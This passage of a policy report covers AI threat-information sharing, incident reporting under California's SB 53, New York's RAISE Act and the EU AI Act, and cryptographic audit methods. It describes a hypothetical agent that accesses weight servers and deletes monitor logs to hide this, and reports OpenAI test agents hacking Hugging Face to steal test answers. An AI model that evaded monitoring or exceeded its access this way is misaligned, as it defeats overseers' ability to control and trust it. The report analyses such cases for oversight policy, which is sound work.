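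The US antitrust authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, but they have issued no equivalent statement for AI. Even with such a statement, private plaintiffs could still sue. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports one such case, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Company lawyers will have noticed the case, although it doesn't concern threat signals.

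The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would give companies a defence for exchanging information about listed AI security risks, including copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose. Recipients would lose the defence unless they had reasonable internal controls against other uses of the information. This would give some legal force to the kind of limits on use that the Forum now sets by agreement. The defence would not cover price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information.

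The contentious part of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit AI systems if they first notify the Justice Department. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek exemptions so they can agree to limit development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes similar hostility to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A bill that covered only information sharing would avoid most of this objection.

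It isn't clear how much more companies would share if the law were certain. The Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. Its writers are not neutral, since they had earlier drafted a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Companies may also find it easier to blame the law than to admit that they don't want to help a rival.

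Data can also carry antitrust risk without much privacy risk, or the reverse. Usage totals can reveal a company's sales without exposing any individual. A stolen card number that someone copying AI models used at three companies reveals almost nothing about sales, but it may expose the card's owner.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The bill is modeled on a US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

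Before sharing an indicator, a company has to check for and remove any information that it knows to be personal and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. Suppose someone sends the hospital's staff a fake email with a harmful attachment. The hospital can share the sender's address, the link and the attachment's fingerprint, because these help others block the attack. It should remove the name of the nurse who received the email.

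This sets a fairly low standard for data minimisation. The company has to remove only what it knows to be personal, and it can keep the attacker's details. If the attacker took over an innocent person's account, that person's address could count as directly related to the threat and be shared with everyone.

People can't sue a company for sharing that follows the Act's rules, and such sharing doesn't break antitrust law. This protects contributors from pointless lawsuits, but it also makes it harder for someone harmed by a carelessly shared indicator to get redress from the company that sent it.

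Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has struggled to agree on a lasting renewal. The Act has lapsed twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). One lapse came during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). In November 2026, the protections were due to end on 11 December and industry groups were asking for an extension to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies can still share information during a lapse, but without the statutory protections. A company that has spent months setting up an exchange may hesitate to rely on protections that could end in a few weeks.

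Even while it is in force, the Act is poorly suited to model copying. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. Stolen passwords and break-ins would usually count as threats. But someone who pays for an account and uses the answers to train a competing model may have only breached a contract, and whether the exclusion covers business contracts is a legal question. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Schiff's office of his bill, states that no equivalent protection exists for sharing information about AI threats.

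### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Forum's agreement covers six companies. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 technology organisations led by NVIDIA, proposed a wider scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes its draft principles. Organisations would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, SAFE would promptly warn anyone affected, and reviewers would look for lessons rather than assign blame. No single vendor would control the findings.

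Near misses are probably the most valuable part. Suppose the hospital's agent tries to open payroll files it has no permission to see, and the system blocks it. Nothing has gone wrong, so nobody outside the hospital hears of it. Yet if agents at 30 other organisations did the same after the same software update, the pattern would be important. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out in Muncaster's article that there is often no patch to issue for such behaviour and no signature to match.

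Much of this could work with metadata, such as the agent's version, the kind of tool it tried to use, the permission the agent lacked and the fact that the system blocked the attempt. Explaining why the agent tried would usually require its instructions and the preceding steps, which may contain patients' details.

SAFE may also publish tests and detection rules. Once reviewers have turned an incident into a rule, each organisation can run it on its own logs without sharing them. Someone still has to share enough detail about the incident for reviewers to write a working rule.

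### Aviation's pool and the child-safety exchange

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007 with the backing of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets competing airlines pool safety data. More than 40 airlines, which account for about 99 per cent of US commercial airline operations, supply flight-recorder data and voluntary reports from their crews. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, removes identifying details and analyses the whole pool. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry's rate, but can't look up a competitor's.

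The Tech Coalition, an industry group against online child sexual abuse, launched an exchange called Lantern in November 2023. When a participating company finds someone abusing or grooming children on its service, it can upload signals such as a username, an email address or the fingerprint of an image. Other companies then check whether that person is on their services too. In an early trial, Meta removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts after the file-hosting company Mega sent it web addresses. The Tech Coalition reports that companies had uploaded about 768,000 signals by the end of 2023 and added about 296,000 in 2024. Companies took action against roughly 100,000 accounts in 2024 after following up signals.

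| | ASIAS | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| What contributors supply | Flight data and crews' reports | Details of suspected abusers and illegal material |
| What recipients get | Industry-wide rates and studies | Individual signals |
| Does it need to identify anyone? | No, it looks for dangerous patterns | Yes, it looks for particular people |
| Main privacy protection | Removing identities and limiting access | Rules on what to share and how to act on it |

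AI companies' near misses and safeguard weaknesses resemble aviation hazards, and a third party could remove most identities before sharing the lesson. Model copying resembles Lantern's problem, because a report must include details about specific accounts to help other companies find them.

Hiding which company contributed a report would be harder in AI than in aviation. A near-miss report could have come from many of 40 airlines, but among six AI companies, a jailbreak report that mentions one model's peculiar way of refusing immediately identifies that model's maker.

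Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them either. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. US investigators later found that helicopters and airliners had come too close there 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA already had records that could have revealed the trend.

### Wrong flags and how they spread

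Lantern's figures show how many accounts companies acted against, but not how many of those decisions were wrong. In 2022 the New York Times described a father who photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. The case predates Lantern and involved only one company, but if Google had passed on his email address, he might have lost accounts elsewhere too.

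The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has warned of "content cartels", in which large platforms jointly make decisions that outsiders can't examine. Sharing signals can also create circular evidence. For example, company A might flag a customer by mistake, company B might flag the customer because A did, and A might then treat B's flag as confirmation. Recording each signal's original source would prevent this.

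Suppose a million people each have an account with each of six AI companies, and each company independently and wrongly flags one account in 10,000. If each company acts only on its own flags, about 600 people lose one account each. If every company automatically closes the account of anyone another company has flagged, the same 600 people lose all six accounts, for a total of about 3,600 accounts.

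The Tech Coalition replies that signals are clues rather than proof, and that companies are meant to investigate for themselves and apply their own rules before acting. In the example, if the other five companies looked into each flag and caught nine out of ten mistakes, the total would fall from 3,600 to 900. The coalition also commissioned a human rights assessment of Lantern. Lantern's defenders argue that without it, an abuser banned from one platform can go on abusing the same children on another.

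Independent review is a good answer if companies actually do it, and antitrust law gives AI companies another reason to decide separately. But review also reduces customers' privacy. A signal containing only an email address and the word "copying" reveals little about the customer, but it also gives the recipient little to check, so the recipient has to examine that customer's activity on its own service, perhaps including the prompts. Attaching some of the evidence to the signal would make mistakes easier to catch but would expose more about the customer.

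The harm caused by inaction is also a weaker argument for sharing information about copying than about child abuse. If a company takes an extra day to investigate a suspected copier, the copier may collect more answers, but no child is at risk in the meantime. Toner told senators that many measures against copying are likely to flag legitimate activity too. Those who could be wrongly flagged include researchers who test models with thousands of similar prompts, and the unrelated customers whose requests passed through the proxy network Anthropic described.

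AI companies can ask a flagged customer to verify their identity, or slow down their requests, before closing the account. Shared signals should also expire, since internet addresses and payment cards change hands. A company that reverses a decision should have to send the correction to everyone who received the original flag. Otherwise a customer who wins an appeal at one company could remain under suspicion at others without knowing which ones to contact.

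## Reports and logs owed to governments

AI companies voluntarily warn each other about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. Several governments now also require companies to report serious incidents. The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes sharing from reporting. Companies share information continuously and in several directions, usually before anything has gone wrong, so that everyone can prevent harm. They report to an authority after a specific event, mostly because the law requires it.

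AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three US states with such laws for the most advanced models. Only California's law is already in force.

### One incident under California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An analysis by the legislature, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

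- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
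- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events in which nobody has yet suffered harm.

Suppose that on 3 March 2026 an AI company's internal research agent accesses, without permission, a server that holds model weights. The agent then edits the log its monitor reads, deleting the entries that show the access. On 9 March an engineer compares the log with a backup and notices the missing entries. The company's raw records contain every command, the agent's reasoning and the names of the servers.

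If the company decides that the event qualifies, it has until 24 March, 15 days after the discovery, to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four things the reporting form must include.

| Required field | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | A model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, outside a test, and had reached model weights |
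| Short and plain description | A research agent opened a restricted server and deleted the log entries that showed it |
| Whether internal use was involved | Yes |

The report leaves out almost everything in the raw records. Its four fields don't include the model's version, how many agents took part or what the company has fixed, although Cal OES could add such questions because the law sets only a minimum. Cal OES must review the report, but the reporting section doesn't expressly let it demand the underlying log, so it has little to check the company's description against. The company may send an amended report if it learns more.

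If the company discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.

Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. Cal OES or the state's attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

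The public version is an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. The March incident might appear as "one case of a model deceiving its developer, during internal use", or only as part of a total.

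### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Developers with annual revenues above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law, as quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, requires these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

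The state could learn from these summaries about a danger before it causes an incident. In the example, the company might have written in January that its agents could reach servers holding weights and that its monitor relied on a log the agents could edit. But the duty covers assessments the company has made, and the company writes the summary, so Cal OES may not learn of a risk the company overlooked.

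The public learns even less from these summaries than from incident reports. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, the public-records exemption applies to them, and the annual report need only cover incidents. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement to publish the internal assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

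### The Hugging Face hack

An incident in July 2026 showed how little the law requires companies to report. AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The broadcaster KQED reports more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local.

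At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In a legal commentary, LawAI reaches a similar but less definite conclusion. Three of the four categories require death, injury or damage on a scale the hack didn't cause. The fourth is deception, and LawAI doubts that the hack fits because the agents would have to have deceived OpenAI, not just broken into Hugging Face. The agents were also taking a test at the time, and it is unclear whether the test was designed to produce such behaviour.

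The gap was partly deliberate, because legislators amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. LawAI calls this threshold exceptionally high for "a basic, low-cost reporting requirement" and points out that governments would want this information before mass harm occurs.

The news site CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI's own investigation, the behaviour behind the hack emerged in its research environment more than two months beforehand. If OpenAI noticed it then, a duty to report near misses could have given the state several weeks' warning. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

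The first annual report may well leave out the year's best-known AI incident, so a low total in January would be poor evidence that 2026 was a safe year.

### Whether anonymity works with so few companies

Very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose there are eight, and they report six incidents in a year. If Cal OES sorts these by quarter, by the four kinds of incident and by whether internal use was involved, the table has

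4 × 4 × 2 = 32

cells. If incidents fell evenly across the cells, any one of them would have about an 85 per cent chance, (31/32)⁵, of being alone in its cell. A reader who remembers that one company had trouble with its internal agents that summer could probably identify the matching entry.

Publishing only the total of six would reveal less, but a company that filed four of the reports would know that its seven competitors filed the other two. As with the three cloud providers, adding enough noise to hide one company's entire contribution would obscure a total this small.

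Anonymity also matters more for deception during internal use, which people outside the company may not know about, than for an event that kills people or destroys $1 billion of property. The press will usually cover an event that serious and will often have named the company already. An annual total that doesn't break incidents down by kind or quarter could protect the company in the March example quite well.

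Critics dislike that protection. CalMatters (2025) points out that the public won't learn from the annual report which models pose a threat. The total would be the same for six incidents involving one company's model as for one incident at each of six companies, but a hospital choosing a supplier would want to know which had happened. The hospital is also less likely than a rival AI company to have the outside knowledge needed to figure that out.

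Naming the model would have a drawback too, because the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If a report led to bad publicity, the company in the example would have more reason to decide that its agent's deception didn't "materially" increase the risk. A reasonable compromise would be to name the model after a fixed delay that gives the developer time to fix the fault. Customers would still get the information, but later.

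### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Its thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm match California's, and its incident reports are also exempt from public-records law. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reports to include the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short, plain description. In December 2025, CalMatters reported that the state planned to rewrite the law largely to match California's, which also requires information about internal use.

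A new New York state office called DIGIT opened an online portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On 17 November, the state's attorney general launched a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

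If the March incident happened again in 2027 and qualified in both states, the company would have to report it to New York by 12 March and to California by 24 March. It would probably write its first account for New York, based on three days of evidence, then send California a fuller one. But the two states define a reportable incident so similarly that an event like the Hugging Face hack could fall outside both laws.

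### Logs and incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires records of a system's ordinary operation as well as reports of serious failures. The rules below apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to rank job applicants, one of the uses the Act lists.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help people recognise risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its use. The article does not specify which fields most systems must log. The hospital's log might contain the time, the model version, the applicant's score, and codes for the applicant and the person who reviewed the score, all of which could be operational metadata.

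The Act sets more specific logging rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, who checked the result, and the input that led to a match. That input could be a photograph of someone's face, so the logs must include content as well as metadata.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, here the hospital. Each must keep its logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the supplier runs the system on its own servers and sends the hospital a copy of the log, both may have to keep their copies.

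Neither the provider nor the hospital routinely sends its logs to a government. Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, an authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and Article 26 requires the hospital to cooperate with authorities. California's reporting section gives authorities no similar right to see the log behind a company's report.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the ranking system consistently marked down applicants with foreign names, this could qualify even though nobody was injured. A hospital that discovered this would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authority that supervises such products.

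The provider must report to that authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Article 55 separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

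| Record | Fields | Recipient | Confidentiality | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Date, reasons, short description, internal use or not | Cal OES | Exempt from public-records law | Anonymised, combined information once a year |
| California internal-risk summary | Summary of the company's own assessments | Cal OES | Exempt, and only for staff who need it | Nothing routinely |
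| New York incident report | Date, reasons and short description in the 2025 bill | The state, through DIGIT | Exempt from public-records law | Not the reports themselves |
| EU log | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Stays with provider and deployer, and authorities can ask for it | Article 78 limits disclosure by authorities | Nothing routinely |
| EU serious-incident report | No list in Article 73 | Authority in the country where the incident happened | Article 78 limits disclosure by authorities | Not the reports themselves |

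### The new EU dates

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when supporting measures were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates.

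Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank applicants, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies. The delays are 16 and 12 months, respectively (*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the changes). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delays to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

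Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a separate chapter on monitoring systems after their sale, so its start date may not have moved with theirs. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules on which systems count as high-risk apply.

### Six months of logs against the duty to delete

Data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but the AI Act requires them to keep logs in case somebody needs them later. Suppose the hospital rejects an applicant on 1 March 2028 and deletes its detailed logs after 30 days, as in the earlier example. The record would be gone by April, but Article 26(6) would normally require the hospital to keep it until at least 1 September.

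If the applicant asks the hospital in May to erase her data, the hospital can probably refuse to erase the log, because the GDPR exempts data that another law requires an organisation to keep. After September that argument is weaker, and the hospital has to show that the system's purpose justifies keeping the log longer. If she then complains of discrimination in November, deleting the log may have destroyed the best evidence for her claim.

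The two laws conflict less if the hospital separates metadata from content. It could keep the score, the model version and the reviewer's code for a year, and delete the text of the application much sooner. The remaining records would show whether a person reviewed the score and whether other applicants received similar ones. They might not show why the system gave her a low score, because the reason could depend on the deleted text.

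Testing for discrimination creates pressure to hold more sensitive data, because checking whether the system treats ethnic groups differently may require knowing applicants' ethnicity. The omnibus allows more organisations, including hospitals that deploy high-risk systems, to use such data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law "provides otherwise", but the GDPR sets no number of days for a log. It's also unclear whether an organisation could rely on the GDPR's general duty to limit storage and delete a log after three months. Organisations would be safer keeping a small log for the full six months than a detailed one for three.

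Official guidance should eventually help. The European Data Protection Board is preparing joint guidelines with the AI Office on how the AI Act fits with data protection law (*109th Plenary meeting*). *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that a draft for public comment would come within months. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) said in June that the final version could follow by the end of the year. The two bodies don't appear to have published a draft yet.

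An EDPB official whom Roccia quotes said the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, and would include concrete examples. She didn't mention how long to keep logs. The guidelines could still address this, since Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, lists traceability among the areas where the two laws meet.

### Mandatory reports and candour

The Frontier Model Forum wants legislators to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary sharing. Its brief warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It also warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a full explanation of the cause, and that requiring reports doesn't give an authority the staff to respond to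 them.

The Forum's main concern is that companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so can trigger a duty to report them to the state. This is plausible even when the duty depends only on the incident and not on whether the company has told others. In the March example, a warning to a competitor on 10 March would prove that the company already knew about the deception, so a regulator could use it to show that a report in April was late. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to tell no one until it had decided whether it had to report the incident.

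The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. Voluntary disclosure also has a weak record. A Stanford group found that only 3 of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. Cal OES justifies mandatory reporting by arguing that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published its account days after the victim announced the breach.

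In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the point of SB 53 is to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 doesn't yet ensure this, since it missed the Hugging Face hack.

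California could lower its threshold without asking for much more data. It could require the same four fields whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers, even if no one is hurt. Such events should be rare enough for officials to read every report, and a company could file one before it knows the cause. To keep companies candid with each other, the law could bar regulators from using a warning shared with other companies as evidence that a report was late. This would make it harder to punish a company that knowingly delayed, but regulators could still use its internal records if they had the power to demand them.

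## How an auditor can check metadata without seeing everything

It is easier to send false or selective figures to a recipient who sees less. The hospital in the earlier example reported 590 emails in a week, with 540 approved by a person, including 160 approved within ten seconds. If it had written 60 instead of 160, or left out its most careless department, the regulator would have had nothing to check the figures against. False inputs to joint totals and selective incident reports are hard to spot for the same reason.

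An independent auditor can check a small part of the log, or a mathematical proof about all of it, and tell the regulator whether the totals are right. The regulator could also check the totals by demanding the whole log, but that would expose the information the totals were meant to keep private.

### Fixing the log before anyone checks it

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record now, so that an auditor can detect later changes. A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of many records into one. The hospital and the auditor would use it like this:

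1. The hospital adds a long random number to each record, so that nobody can guess the record from its fingerprint, and fingerprints the two together.
2. The hospital joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, called the root. For four records A, B, C and D, with H for the fingerprinting function, root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) ).
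3. At the end of the week, the hospital publishes the root, which reveals nothing about the emails.
4. The hospital reports its totals.
5. The auditor picks some records at random.
6. The hospital opens those records. To open B, it hands over B with its random number, the fingerprint of A, and the combined fingerprint of C and D. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the published one.

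If the hospital has changed B since it published the root, the two roots won't match. Each opening needs about ten neighbouring fingerprints in a log of 590 records and about 20 in a log of a million.

The hospital must publish the root before it learns which records the auditor will pick, or it could correct those and falsify the rest. Using a public lottery to pick the records would reassure the hospital that the auditor isn't singling out particular managers. If the hospital claims to have lost a record, the auditor has to count it as false, because otherwise the hospital could hide any embarrassing record by claiming to have lost it.

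### How many records to open

If a fraction *f* of a large log is false and the auditor opens *n* records, the chance of opening at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the log is false, a random sample of 300 records has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent is false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the auditor needs about 3,000 records to bring it back to 95 per cent. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 records would work about as well for a log of a million emails as for the 30,700 or so that the hospital would log in a year.

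Opening a false record helps only if the auditor can tell it is false. If the hospital shortened the approval times before it calculated the fingerprints, every record would still match the root. The auditor has to compare the opened records with something the hospital's log-keepers don't control, such as the agent maker's records or the managers' recollections. If this comparison exposes only half of the false records the auditor opens, the auditor has to open 600 records instead of 300.

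A sample gives only a rough check on the totals. The hospital reported that 27 per cent of its emails were approved within ten seconds. A random sample of 300 emails would estimate the true share to within about five percentage points, so if the hospital had falsely reported 24 per cent, the auditor could easily have missed it.

### Events that never reached the log

An auditor can't find an email missing from the log by opening more records. If the agent sent 50 emails through a route that bypassed the log, all 590 records could be genuine and the weekly total would still be wrong. The auditor needs an outside count to find the gap, such as the mail server's. If the server shows 640 messages from the agent's account, 50 are missing from the log. Numbering the events in order would reveal later deletions, but not events that never got a number.

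A commitment also can't protect records from changes made before the root exists. In the invented incident under California's law, an AI agent deleted the log entries that showed its access to model weights. If the company had published a root every hour, an engineer could have proved the deletion of any entry that an earlier root covered. Entries that the agent deleted before a root covered them would have left no trace in the tree.

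As with the medical AI logs, a random sample misses most rare events. If two of the year's 30,700 emails went to the wrong patient, an auditor who opened 300 records at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of opening the record of at least one of them.

The people whose records are opened lose some privacy, even though they were picked at random. Detecting falsification that is ten times rarer means opening ten times as many records. The same sample exposes a larger share of a small log. An auditor who opened 300 of the hospital's records every week would read about half the log in a year. Opening 300 records over the whole year, about six a week, would expose only 1 per cent of the log but would reveal little about any particular week.

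The hospital can reduce the exposure by fingerprinting each field separately, which lets it reveal the approval and its time while keeping the folder path hidden. But the auditor may need the hidden fields to find the same email on the mail server, so hiding more of each record makes it harder to check whether the record is true.

### Attestation by hardware

A protected area of a processor can check a total without showing anyone the records. It produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The regulator could approve a short counting program, and the hospital could run it on the log inside the protected area. The attestation would show that this program read a log with the published root and counted 160 quick approvals. This checks the total exactly, but the program would miss any events left out of the log.

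In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for testing AI models. The auditor sends encrypted test questions and code into the protected area, and the developer sends its encrypted model. The program runs the test, releases a single result and signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. A public log stores that statement. Users can later receive a similar statement with each reply, showing that the reply came from the tested model.

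The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's protected hardware, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At these prices, the protected system costs about 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processor and 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that compares the unprotected processor with the graphics chip. The protected system was also about 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

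The attestation proves that a particular program gave a particular score to a particular model, but not that the test was any good. Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model and the test questions.

Attestation would be more useful for computing records if the chip itself did the logging, because the operator would have less chance to leave anything out. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

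### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a recipient verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it or relying on a chip's maker. The statement must describe an exact computation, such as "the log with this root contains 160 approvals under ten seconds". According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes little computation, while producing one takes much more. Counting the rows of a log takes far less computation than running a language model, so producing a proof of the hospital's totals should be practical.

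Proving which model produced a reply is much harder. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its replies came from that model. This would expose a provider that quietly switched its customers to a cheaper model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), by the maker of a competing system, gives the most detailed comparison. FlashProve proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, without revealing the parameters. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

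By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, and only whether it was the model's top choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice that chatbots often make among likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete one. The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In two sets of text, the whole-number version's top choice differed from the usual version's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. The proof therefore describes what customers receive only if the provider serves them the whole-number version.

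Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters. But the proofs are larger, at about 111 to 500 megabytes, and they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's parameters, and so recommends Sable for models whose parameters are already public.

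Random sampling would make these costs easier to bear. Suppose a provider commits to a million replies and then has to prove 300 that an auditor picks. Even at 95 times the normal cost, the proofs would add less than 3 per cent to the provider's computing bill:

300 × 95 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2.9%

If 1 per cent of the replies came from a different model, the auditor would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting this. The developer can also reuse the commitment to the model in later audits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proposes a way to prove how someone trained a model, notes that the developer has to compute this commitment only once, at publication.

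Proofs can also cover test results. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues combine proofs of a model's answers into a certificate for its score. Without it, customers have to take the score on trust.

### OpenMined's audits

OpenMined, the non-profit that argued for giving auditors "answers, not data", has tried this with several companies. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes its software, PySyft, which lets a researcher propose a question and, if the owner of the data or model approves it, receive the answer without learning anything else about the system.

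| Audit | Who took part | What they asked | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
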